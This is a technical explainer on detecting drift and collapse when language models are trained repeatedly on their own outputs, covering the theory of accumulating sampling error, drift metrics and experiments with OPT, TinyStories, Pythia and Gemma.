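# Detecting drift in models trained repeatedly on their own outputs

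## How a model trains on its own outputs and what has to be detected

Self-training means training a machine-learning model on its own outputs. Developers of large language models use it because human-written solutions are scarce and expensive, while a model can generate any number of solutions. They often repeat the process, using the newly trained model to produce the next batch of training data. Each cycle is called a round, and the model before the first round is called the starting model.

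Repeated training also lets faults spread from one round to the next, because the model changed by one round generates the data for the following one. The test scores that developers usually watch may keep rising while this happens, so catching a fault early requires measurements chosen for that purpose and a rule for acting on them.

### One round, step by step

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and a random draw picks one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) writes this as p(y | x) for an answer y to a prompt x. If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.6 and the second 0.5, the answer has probability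 0.3. All possible answers and their probabilities make up the model's output distribution. There are too many answers to list, so researchers study the distribution through samples. Raising a setting called temperature spreads the draws over more tokens, while lowering it favours the likeliest ones.

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPECTRUM*, describe a round in its simplest form. They have a small coding model write 16 programs for each of 291 programming tasks, then train the model on all 4,656 results, including the wrong, empty and duplicate ones. Training adjusts the model to give those texts a higher probability. The adjusted model then writes the programs for the next round, and the researchers run five rounds in all.

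Training a model on its own outputs can change how it solves a task, even if every program it trains on is correct. Suppose a model solves a task in three ways, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The chance that 16 samples contain no example of the rarest way is 0.95 to the 16th power, or about 44%. If none appears, training shifts probability towards the other two ways. If the rarest way's probability then falls to 0.02, the chance that it is missing from the next 16 samples rises to about 72%.

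### What enters the training set

Loops differ most in which outputs the developer keeps for training. The simplest loops keep nearly all of them. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, a paper from Apple, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution for each of about 10,000 competition problems and removed only empty answers and one-line stubs. They still shaped the data somewhat by choosing the temperature and cutting off the least likely tokens during sampling.

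Other loops keep only outputs that match a known answer. In *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and the reasoning enters the training set if the answer is right. For problems it got wrong, the model receives the correct answer as a hint and tries again. Successful second attempts are added without the hint, so they look like unaided solutions. The filter checks only the final answer, so wrong reasoning can pass. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that such hints substantially increased the number of solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning.

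When there is no answer key, training data can be selected by a majority vote among the model's own answers. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) sampled 32 chains of reasoning per question and kept those that ended in the most common answer. In one example, the question is to calculate a restaurant bill with a $10 appetizer, four $20 dishes and a 20% tip. Two samples arrive at $108 and a third, which omits the appetizer, arrives at $96, so the two that agree become training data. Huang, Gu and colleagues note that the most common answer is "not necessarily a correct answer". Agreement correlated with correctness on their grade-school mathematics problems, but an error that the model makes consistently will also win the vote.

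The model can also grade its own outputs. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model write four responses to each prompt and score them from 0 to 5, then trained it to prefer the best response to the worst. Because the same model writes and grades, each round of training also changes the grader. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, a 2026 method, the model samples several solutions, verifies them, and trains on the ones that pass.

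A program or test suite is harder to game as a judge. Singh and colleagues automatically score generated code as right or wrong and train on what passes. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports three rounds of self-training, using a check that each generated program launches properly. On families of tasks held out from training, the share of programs that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 42.2%. The check adds information from outside the model in each round, but only about what it tests.

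In self-play, the model generates the questions as well as the answers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger's main reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the Solver's answers that match its most common answer. The reward is 1 when half the answers match and 0.2 when 90% do. The developers then have the Challenger write 8,000 questions and the Solver answer each one ten times. They keep a question if three to seven of its answers match the most common one, and they use that answer as the label for training the Solver.

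This pushes the questions towards the edge of the Solver's ability, where its votes are also least reliable. Using GPT-4o's answers as the truth, Huang and colleagues found that label accuracy fell from 79% to 69% to 63% over three rounds. Because both the questions and the labels change from round to round, a developer cannot use the Solver's score inside the loop to compare it with its predecessor.

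### Self-distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model, an earlier copy of it, or the same model with extra information in its prompt. Training a model on its own sampled text, as Zhang, Long and their colleagues do, is a form of self-distillation. A finer-grained version compares the student's and teacher's probabilities token by token.

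*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) uses the version in which the teacher gets extra information. The model first writes a question, a line of reasoning and a candidate answer. The student sees only the question and writes a response. The teacher also sees the reasoning and candidate answer, and at each point in the student's response it produces its own probabilities for the next token. If the student gives the token "18" a probability of 0.4 at some point and the teacher gives it 0.8, training moves the student towards 0.8. After training, the student should be able to match the teacher without the extra information.

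The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, which keeps one bad batch from abruptly changing the targets. The extra information also comes from the model, so Sick and colleagues keep a question only if the model can reproduce its answer both in a fresh context and after a paraphrase. They acknowledge that this measures consistency and that errors the model makes consistently still pass the filter.

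### Measuring the change

Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a task the model solves with probability a, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − a)^k. With a = 0.4, pass@1 is 40% and pass@4 is 87%.

Averages over tasks are harder to interpret. A model that solves each of two tasks half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@4 of about 94%. A model that always solves one task and never the other has a pass@1 and a pass@4 of 50%. Comparing the two scores therefore gives some information about the range of problems a model can solve, but Long and colleagues prove that it gives none about variety among the correct answers. Two models can have identical pass@k at every k even if one always writes the same correct program and the other produces ten different ones with equal probability. Two correct samples contain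 one distinct program from the first model and an average of 1.9 from the second.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a given text. If the model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a text, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. A model that assigned every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If the starting model opens its answers in two ways, each half the time, and some rounds later the split is 90 to 10, the entropy has dropped from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

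KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, and it depends on the direction of the comparison. In the same example, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.53 bits, and that of the old from the new is 0.74 bits. If the rarer opening vanished completely, the first divergence would rise only to 1 bit, while the second would become infinite. A developer worried about disappearing content will therefore want the second, although a few very rare tokens can dominate its estimates.

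### Drift and degradation

Drift is any measurable change in a model's behaviour between training rounds. Degradation is drift that makes the model worse at something it is meant to do. A large KL divergence shows that the model has drifted, but not whether it has degraded.

The drift in the Apple experiment was welcome. After one round of training on its own unchecked programs, Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved from 42.4% to 55.3% pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. Its pass@5 rose even more, from 53.5% to 71.6%, so the gain did not reduce the number of problems the model could solve. Better sampling settings don't explain the improvement, since Zhang and colleagues tried a range of temperatures on the original model and never got above 43.5%.

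Long and colleagues ran five rounds of a similar recipe and got a more mixed result. Pass@1 rose from 37.9% to 41.5%, but the average number of structurally distinct correct programs among 64 samples fell by a third, from 12.8 to 8.5. Pass@64 fell from 72.0% to 70.4%, a difference of eight tasks out of 500, which may be luck in a single training run. The loss of variety is harder to dismiss. The trained model is better for someone who takes the first program offered, but less useful to a system that searches through many candidates and to the next round of self-training, which can only learn from what the model still produces. Judged by those last two uses, the model has degraded, and pass@1 alone would show only the improvement.

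Model collapse, which has been observed in experiments on unselected text, is degradation in which rare content disappears first, and then the output distribution narrows or stops resembling the original data. Drift can also be unwanted even when it doesn't affect correctness, as when goblins began appearing in ChatGPT's answers in spring 2026.

### Accept, hold or roll back

After each round, the developer can accept the new model, hold it back for more measurement, or roll back to an earlier one. A false alarm occurs when the developer rejects a sound round, and a miss occurs when the developer accepts a damaged one. Delay is the time between when a fault occurs and when the alarm is raised.

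Tests for drift can easily produce false alarms. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a model twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, with no training in between. They took one answer per problem and turned off random sampling. On the second test, the model failed nine problems it had solved before and solved six it had failed. If it had been trained between the tests, these changes would have looked like damage from the training.

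Borderline cases are also common. In one test by Sick and colleagues, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 47.7% after seven rounds and 46.2% after twelve. Repeating the standard training with different random seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so a fall of 1.5 points is only suggestive. Holding is the natural response. A stricter alarm would not resolve these cases, since fewer false alarms generally mean more misses. Repeated checks make this tradeoff worse. A test that wrongly flags 5% of sound rounds has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in twenty independent checks.

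Detection delay should be counted in rounds rather than days. Suppose round 3 teaches the model a wrong rule. If the developer notices before round 4 begins, only one model has to be discarded. If the developer notices after round 6, four models carry the rule, and faulty models wrote the training data for rounds 4, 5 and 6. A three-day delay is less than one round if rounds last a week, but seventy-two rounds if they last an hour. Some developers, including Zelikman and colleagues, restart training from the original model in every round. This clears the fault from the weights, but the training data still come from the latest model and can bring the fault back.

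A developer who waits for a visible fall in accuracy can train several rounds past the best model. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for fifteen rounds. Accuracy peaked at round 4, but the sustained decline began only at round 9, five rounds later. An early alarm's lead time is the number of rounds by which it precedes the loss.

A drift alarm needs something fixed to measure against. A frozen reference set is a collection of prompts, tasks or texts that the developer fixes before the first round, never trains on, and uses to measure every round. Developers have to actively check that it stays out of the training data. Xu and colleagues, for example, compared both problem identifiers and text fingerprints to make sure their training problems did not overlap with their tests.

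A frozen control is a copy of the starting model that gets no further training and goes through the same evaluation as the trained model. Because the control doesn't change, any gains or losses it appears to show are measurement noise. A developer can call a change in the trained model drift only if it is larger than that noise.

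## What theory says about errors that accumulate over rounds

Sampling error alone can degrade a model trained repeatedly on its own outputs, because a finite sample never quite matches the distribution it came from and the mismatch carries over to the next round. Theorists have studied this in models simple enough to solve by hand, then worked out which conclusions also hold in more realistic ones.

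### A model refitted to its own samples

We start with a Gaussian, or bell curve, with variance σ². In each round, we draw n numbers from the current Gaussian and fit a new one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The fitted mean is the sample average, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from it.

This fitted variance is slightly too small on average. The samples' average squared distance from the true mean is σ² in expectation, but the fit measures distance from the sample mean, which is closer to the samples. This lowers the expected variance by σ²/n, to (1 − 1/n)σ². The expected variance shrinks by the same fraction each round, so after T rounds it is (1 − 1/n)^T of the original. With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is expected to remain after 100 rounds.

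Each round also shifts the mean by a random amount, and nothing pulls it back. Over the same 100 rounds, its expected squared displacement reaches 63% of the original variance, so it typically ends up about 0.8 original standard deviations from where it began. This 63% and the 37% expected to remain as variance within the model add up to the original variance, so the loop converts spread within the model into uncertainty about where the model will end up.

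A typical run does worse than the expected value suggests. A few runs keep a wide spread and pull up the average, while half of all runs have less than about 13% of their original variance left. About 8% of runs have more variance than they started with. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n when fitting the variance keeps the expected value constant, but the median still falls to about 36%. Noisier fitting speeds up the loss. In a toy simulation in *ForTIFAI* (2025), a Gaussian fitted by exact maximum likelihood degraded slowly, while one with random noise added to each estimate quickly lost its tails.

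Rare items disappear in a similar way. Suppose a model produces some item with probability 0.001, and the next model copies the frequencies in a sample of 1,000. The sample misses the item with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model gives the item probability zero, so it can never return. An item that survives faces a similar risk in the next round, and the overall chance of losing it by the fifth round is about 73%.

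Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called this disappearance of the tails "model collapse". The frequency-copying model ends up repeating a single item forever. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, showed that each item's chance of being that item equals its share of the first sample. An item that appears once in a first sample of 1,000 therefore has a 99.9% chance of vanishing.

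Language models don't copy frequencies this literally. They give every token some probability above zero, and training on related texts can bring back an answer that the sample missed. A missed answer can therefore return, unlike in the simple model. But if its probability has dropped to one in a million, a loop that draws 1,000 samples per round has only about a 0.1% chance of drawing it in any given round.

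### Zero change on average, growing variance

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, analysed a loop that repeatedly draws responses from the current model and then takes one gradient step, a small adjustment of the model's parameters. They proved that the parameters form a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value equals its current value.

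Suppose a model chooses between two answers, giving A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and one parameter, the log-odds of A, controls the choice. With a step size of η, training on a sampled A raises the parameter by 0.3η, and training on a sampled B lowers it by 0.7η. The average move is 0.7 × 0.3η − 0.3 × 0.7η, which is zero. But each move has a variance of 0.21η², and the variances of successive steps add up, so the parameter tends to drift further from its starting point, with no preferred direction.

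Drift with no preferred direction can still reduce variety on average. Huang, Yan and colleagues proved that expected entropy falls at each step if entropy, as a function of the parameters, curves downwards along every possible update. This condition always holds in the frequency-copying model, because entropy is a concave function of the probabilities. It doesn't always hold for a network's parameters. In the two-answer example, it holds only while the likelier answer has a probability below about 82%. The theorem therefore explains how a balanced choice becomes lopsided, but it doesn't show that the model ends up giving only one answer.

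The usual explanation for falling entropy is that training favours whatever the model already produces most. Huang, Yan and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign, so that each step made the sampled responses less probable. This penalised common answers most, which should have raised entropy. Their theory predicted that entropy would still fall on average, through rare but large drops, and they observed such drops in their experiment. This is good evidence that noise on its own contributes to the fall in entropy.

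The lemma assumes plain gradient descent and fresh samples at every step. Its proof shows that the variance added per step is proportional to the square of the step size and inversely proportional to the number of samples, so larger batches slow the drift but do not stop it.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

Whether noise builds up without limit depends largely on what the developer does with earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model fits T real examples whose labels contain random noise of variance σ². Each model then relabels the same inputs for its successor, adding fresh noise.

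The first model's expected error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). Dohmatob and colleagues proved that if each new batch replaces the last, every fit adds the same amount again, so the nth model has n times the original error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues later proved that if the developer keeps all earlier batches, including the real one, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original. The error stays bounded because the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data when it is added. Its noise is scaled by 1/i in the weights and by 1/i² in the squared error, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to π²/6.

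They also considered an intermediate case, in which the developer discards old data but has the latest model generate a larger batch each round. The larger batches average away more of the new noise, but each new model still inherits all of its predecessor's error. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Training data for the nth model | 10th model | 100th model | As rounds continue |
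|---|---:|---:|---|
| One batch from the previous model | 10 | 100 | grows in proportion to n |
| n batches, all from the previous model | 2.9 | 5.2 | grows like log n |
| All batches so far, including the real one | 1.55 | 1.63 | stays below 1.65 |

By the 100th model, real examples make up 1% of the accumulated data, and that is enough to keep the error bounded. This result assumes that the model can represent the truth exactly and that nobody has selected the outputs it trains on.

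Keeping old data is good protection against collapse, and this result extends some way beyond linear regression. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that maximum likelihood on accumulating data can avoid collapse under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data tends to zero. The number of samples needs to grow only with a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The protection is not guaranteed for every model, since the same paper constructs artificial models that would learn the truth from enough real data but collapse arbitrarily fast once synthetic data are added.

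Larger batches can make up for discarded data, but they have to grow quickly. If the estimates are unbiased, batch sizes must grow faster than the round number t to keep the accumulated variance finite. An example in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds a small bias of order 1/√n to each estimate, where n is the batch size. Biases of the same sign add up faster than random errors, so batch sizes must then grow faster than t², reaching more than 10,000 times the original batch by round 100.

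### How much outside data is enough

Keeping the first real batch stops the error from growing without limit, and adding new real data every round can make it shrink. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, studied a loop that adds new data each round, a share α of it real and the rest synthetic, and trains on everything gathered so far.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, when the learner trains on n real samples and no synthetic ones, its error must fall at least as fast as n^(−p) for some rate p, uniformly over a broad class of distributions. Second, the measure of distance must be convex, meaning that the distance to a mixture never exceeds the weighted average of the distances to its parts. The error after t rounds is then at most a constant times t^(−min(p, α)), with an extra logarithmic factor if p and α are equal.

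Suppose p = 0.5, a common rate in statistics. If 60% of the new data are real, the bound halves when the number of rounds quadruples. If only 10% are real, halving it takes 1,024 times as many rounds. The loop still converges, but it may be too slow to be useful. This is an upper bound, so actual loops may do better. Wang, Niu and Li also proved that if the real data always come from the same skewed source, the loop converges to the skewed distribution. The theorem is of little use to a developer who runs self-training because there are no new human solutions to add.

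Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi studied exponential families, a class of models that includes the Gaussian and the biased coin, in a loop that replaces its data each round. When fitted by maximum likelihood with no outside data, these models collapse. Adding one outside data point can prevent this, however many synthetic points accompany it. When King's College London announced the *Physical Review Letters* version in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), it claimed that one point could prevent collapse "in all cases". According to the preprint, however, whether and how much outside data help depends on the model and on where the data come from.

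This result assumes that the loop receives one outside point in every round, not one in total, and preventing collapse here means only that the model never gets permanently stuck. In the long run, the probability of finding the model at given parameter values is proportional to exp(−2mD), where m is the number of outside points per round and D is the KL divergence of the model from the outside source. Under this formula, if the source is a single fair coin and the loop receives one outside flip per round, the model's estimate of the probability of heads is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100%. The model hasn't collapsed, but its estimate no longer reflects that the coin is fair. With 50 outside flips per round, the estimate stays within about 5 percentage points of the truth most of the time, and generating more synthetic flips doesn't narrow that range.

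Regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values, can also prevent collapse without any outside data. Jangjoo and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of the Ising model, a standard physics model of interacting magnets. Here too, the model's long-run distribution depends only on the penalty, not on the original data. But a Poisson model, which describes counts, still shrank to zero under one natural choice of penalty until outside data was added to the training loop.

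### Repeated self-distillation

Self-distillation can degrade a model even with no sampling noise. In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) analysed a model that fits a curve to K labelled points. Training picks the smoothest curve whose average squared error is at most ε. The next round replaces the labels with that curve's predictions and fits again.

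Any curve in this setting is a sum of basic shapes, some smooth and some rough. Each round multiplies each shape's contribution by d/(c + d), where d is large for smooth shapes and small for rough ones, and c is a positive number that depends on the error tolerance. If c stays at 0.1, the contribution of a smooth shape with d = 1 falls to 91% of its original size after one round, 68% after four and 39% after ten. For a rough shape with d = 0.1, the corresponding figures are 50%, 6% and 0.1%.

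The early rounds can therefore help. Random errors in the labels tend to show up as rough detail, and removing it reduces overfitting, in which a model learns the noise along with the pattern. Later rounds remove real structure. The labels shrink every round, and c tends to grow as they shrink, so the process speeds up. Eventually the labels are so small that a flat line at zero lies within the tolerance. Training then produces that flat line, and every later round reproduces it.

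Mobahi and colleagues showed that at least (‖y₀‖/√(Kε) − 1)/κ rounds pass before this happens, where ‖y₀‖ is the overall size of the original labels and κ is the ratio of the largest d to the smallest. If the labels are 21 times the size of the tolerance and κ is 10, the minimum is two rounds. In their toy example, a noisy sine wave sampled at 11 points, the solution collapsed after the initial fit and three rounds of self-distillation. Image classifiers in their experiments improved at first and then declined, although the theory applies directly only to extremely wide networks.

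This kind of degradation comes from a preference built into training and applied repeatedly. Chance plays no part in it, so larger samples can't fix it. A developer who treats sampling noise as the only danger would miss it.

### How a model can improve without new information

The results so far make it puzzling that self-training ever works. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, offered an explanation they call sharpening. A model often judges answers better than it produces them, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. Training the model on answers it scores highly makes it more likely to produce such answers in ordinary generation.

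The simplest score for a complete answer is the probability that the model assigns to it. This is easy to calculate for any one answer, but finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard because there are so many candidates. Picking the likeliest token at each step can miss it. Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. After A, it spreads its probability evenly over ten endings, and after B, it gives 90% to a single ending. Picking the likeliest token at each step leads to A and an answer with probability 0.06, but the most probable answer starts with B and has probability 0.36.

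In the basic algorithm that Huang, Block and colleagues study, the model writes N answers to each prompt and is then trained on the one with the highest score. The method works if the starting model produces the best answer often enough, a condition called coverage. If that answer has probability 0.36, a handful of samples will probably include it. If it has probability 0.0001, the algorithm needs tens of thousands of samples. Huang, Block and colleagues proved that methods which only sample answers and look up their probabilities can't avoid this dependence on coverage in the worst case. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely answers can sometimes avoid it.

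Their guarantees concern the highest-scoring answer, which may not be a correct one. A model might be right 40% of the time and, when grading its own answers, accept 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 64% are right, so training on them raises accuracy from 40% to 64%. But if the grader always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the new model produces only answers that the grader already accepts. A second pass with that grader filters out nothing, so accuracy stays at 64% and the remaining errors are wrong answers it accepts.

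### Whether collapse is inevitable without outside data

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue against closed loops in general. A model trained only to imitate its predecessor can at best copy it exactly, which brings no improvement. Imperfect imitation from finite samples loses variety. In the frequency-copying model, the chance that two random outputs differ falls by an average of 1/N per round, where N is the sample size. By the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, processing cannot add information about the world that the inputs lacked.

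Each step of the argument is sound, but together they don't prove that collapse is inevitable. The data-processing inequality limits how much information a model has, but not how much of that information it can use. Zenil and colleagues give the example of an object hidden in one of several boxes. Opening boxes doesn't change what they contain, but the searcher learns more about where the object is. With eight boxes, opening four yields an average of 2 of the 3 bits needed to locate it. Sharpening likewise helps a model use information it already has, so the inequality is not an argument against it.

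Zenil and colleagues also argue that it is too strong to require a fixed minimum share of outside data. In their model, each round mixes a share of the true distribution into the current one. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the initial error disappears even though the shares tend to zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial error remains forever. Whether the error disappears depends on whether the shares add up to infinity. With finite samples, the sample size must also grow fast enough for the correction to outweigh the noise.

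Whether a loop is closed depends on what counts as outside data. Zenil and colleagues include proof checkers, program tests and the rules of chess, since all of these can reject an output however highly the model rates it. On that definition, a coding loop with a reliable test suite isn't closed, even if the model wrote all of its training data. Loops that rely on majority votes or self-grading are much closer to being closed. They can still improve through sharpening, but only within the limits of the model's ability to judge its own outputs. These theorems prove collapse for loops that imitate unselected outputs, fit them by maximum likelihood and discard the old data, but not for loops that rely on votes or self-grading.

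### What a detector should see first

In loops that train on unselected outputs, rare content should disappear long before any average changes noticeably. If each round copies 1,000 samples, an item that starts at one in a thousand has about an 84% chance of vanishing within ten rounds, and an item that starts at one in a hundred has about an 18% chance. Over the same ten rounds, the chance that two random outputs differ falls by only 1%. If the rarest items make up 2% of an accuracy test, losing 84% of them lowers the score by 1.7 percentage points, which is too small a drop for a test of 200 problems to detect reliably. A reference set therefore needs to deliberately include more rare cases than a random sample would contain.

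Tests for drift should compare each new model with the starting model, because random drift accumulates. In the Gaussian loop with 10,000 samples per round, the variance typically changes by about 1.4% in one round but by about 14% over 100 rounds. The variance can rise or fall in a single run, so an alarm triggered only by shrinking variance will miss some of the drift.

For repeated self-distillation, the theory of Mobahi and colleagues predicts a different early sign. Agreement with the original training labels should fall from the first round, even while accuracy on new examples is still rising. The original labels are therefore worth keeping for measurement after training stops using them. A fall in agreement doesn't by itself mean that the model is getting worse, because it also happens in the rounds that improve the model.

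Falling entropy is just as ambiguous in loops that keep only correct answers. Huang, Yan and colleagues proved that an ideal update multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a prompt by the same factor. This preserves the variety among correct answers, but total entropy can still drop sharply. Suppose a model has four equally likely correct answers and 64 equally likely wrong ones. Raising its accuracy from 50% to 90% cuts total entropy from 5 bits to about 2.9, while the entropy among correct answers stays at 2 bits. A detector should track the entropy among correct answers, because in such a loop it falls only when something has gone wrong, such as noise building up from round to round.

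When a model's own grader consistently misses the same errors, the statistics measured inside the training loop still look healthy. Agreement and self-assigned scores rise, and entropy falls as it does in successful sharpening. Only a grader whose verdicts don't depend on the model can distinguish these errors from successful sharpening.

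## Experiments on training with unselected text

Most experiments on model collapse use the kind of loop that the theorems describe, in which each model trains on its predecessor's raw text without any quality check. Researchers then measure how well each model predicts text from outside the loop.

### The OPT-125M experiment

The best-known experiment, by Shumailov and colleagues, used OPT-125M, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it (continued its training on a narrower dataset) on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on the articles from 115 to 34. They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on these continuations, which made up a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They repeated the process and published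 outputs up to round 9.

In the runs that kept no original data, the models lost performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means that perplexity rose from 20 to 28, although that seems inconsistent with the 34 given for the model trained on real text. In a second set of runs, a random 10% of the original data was included in every round, and performance fell only slightly. However, these runs also made ten passes over the data instead of five, which weakens the evidence that keeping real data helped.

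Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare content early collapse and the later loss of resemblance to the original data late collapse. To look for these stages, they used the model trained on real articles to measure how probable the text from later rounds was. More and more of that text was highly probable, as one would expect if rare content was disappearing. The later models also made new kinds of mistakes, producing a growing tail of text that the original model would almost never have written.

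One prompt was about medieval church towers. The round 1 continuation was still about architecture, though it placed a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. By round 5 the continuation was a list of languages, and by round 9 it was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. To check whether repetition was causing the collapse, Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases during generation. With the penalty, the models did worse and their perplexity doubled.

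### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that accumulating data bounds the error in linear regression, and they also tested accumulation on language models. They used TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "real" data here means data from outside the loop. They trained a new model from scratch in every round.

For a model with 9 million parameters, perplexity started at 6.2. When each new batch of stories replaced the last, it rose to 10.9 for the fourth model and 18.4 for the tenth. When the researchers kept every batch, it fell to 5.7 by the fourth model. Accumulated datasets are larger, so they also tried replacing the data with synthetic batches that grew each time. The fourth model's perplexity was 8.8, between the other two results, as the regression theory predicts. Models with up to 126 million parameters showed the same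 contrast between replacing and accumulating.

The later models also trained for more steps, so the fall in perplexity from 6.2 to 5.7 doesn't show that the synthetic stories themselves helped. In another experiment, which used only a fifth of TinyStories, one pass over the stories gave a perplexity of 12.9. Adding three synthetic batches lowered it to 9.8, but three passes over the original stories lowered it to 7.3 with less total training.

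*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also finds that accumulation leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), small language models improved more slowly with more data when synthetic stories were mixed with real ones. *Position* (2025) shows that the disagreement is partly about how to define collapse. Some researchers use the term only when error grows without limit, while others use it for any lasting shortfall in performance caused by synthetic data. A training loop that accumulates data can meet the second definition without meeting the first.

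Accumulation doesn't always protect rare content either. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a similar loop with an image model trained on photographs of faces. With accumulated data, the model's test error rose only slowly, but glasses and accessories disappeared from the faces it generated. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph that contained them, so a test that only measured how well it reproduced given examples would not have detected the change.

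### A matched lineage trained on real text

Each round of these loops trains the model further, and does so on synthetic text. Comparing the result with the starting model therefore can't separate the effect of more training from the effect of synthetic text. A frozen control can't separate them either, because it gets no training.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, separated them by running two lineages from the same starting model. In the synthetic lineage, each model trained on about 5.1 million tokens sampled from its predecessor at temperature 1.0, with no cutoff on unlikely tokens. In the matched lineage, each model trained on the same amount of fresh real text, with the same settings and number of steps. They ran five rounds with Pythia-160M and with Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters.

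By round 5, the synthetic Pythia model had 2.13 times the perplexity of its real-data counterpart on held-out real text. For Gemma, the ratio was 1.46. On a logarithmic scale, these gaps are 0.75 and 0.38 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm equivalent of a bit).

The matched lineage changes the interpretation of both results. Pythia got worse even on real data, with perplexity rising from 23.2 to roughly 30 before levelling off. The synthetic model must therefore have ended near 64, or about 2.75 times the starting value. Comparing it only with the starting model would have attributed the whole rise to self-training, although about a quarter of it (in nats) also occurred with real text. Gemma's real-data lineage improved, so the same comparison would have understated the harm from synthetic text.

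The control can even reverse a conclusion. In *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models for three rounds on their own answers to medical questions, and trained controls repeatedly on the original human answers. For the smaller model size, 0.5 billion parameters, perplexity rose by 9.8 points with self-training and by 11.9 points in the control. Without the control, the 9.8-point rise would look like damage from self-training.

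A more specific measure did distinguish the self-trained models from their controls. Bhandari and Lingthep measured the share of diseases and chemicals named in an answer that also appeared in the research text supplied with the question. That share fell by 16 percentage points in the small self-trained model and rose by 5 in its control. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it fell by 24 points with self-training and rose by 9 in the control. The larger self-trained model's answers also grew from 42 words to 60. Both random seeds gave the same pattern. However, the controls were trained on the same 5,000 examples every round, so repetition may have harmed them, a problem Gupte and colleagues avoided by using fresh text.

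### What changed inside the models

Gupte and colleagues were mainly interested in the models' internal representations. A language model represents every token at each layer as a long list of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret because a single number usually helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that describes each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the original list from them. Researchers use it because individual entries often correspond to something recognisable.

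The team took autoencoders trained on the two starting models and applied them unchanged to every later model. In Pythia, reconstruction accuracy for the synthetic lineage fell further below that of the real-data lineage every round, and the number of dictionary entries in use moved further from the real-data lineage's. This happened with all three dictionary sizes, from 4,096 to 65,536 entries, and was worst with the largest. In Gemma, layer 5 barely changed, layer 12 changed moderately and layer 19 changed a lot.

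They then trained the autoencoders further on each new model, which removed most of the gap in accuracy. So a few dictionary entries could still describe the activations, but the old dictionary no longer fitted them well.

The entries can change meaning even when the fit is good. Suppose one entry shows whether a product review is positive. Rotating that entry and a second one by 45 degrees spreads the signal equally over both. The rebuilt activations stay the same, and a classifier that uses both entries performs as well as before, but one that uses a single entry does worse.

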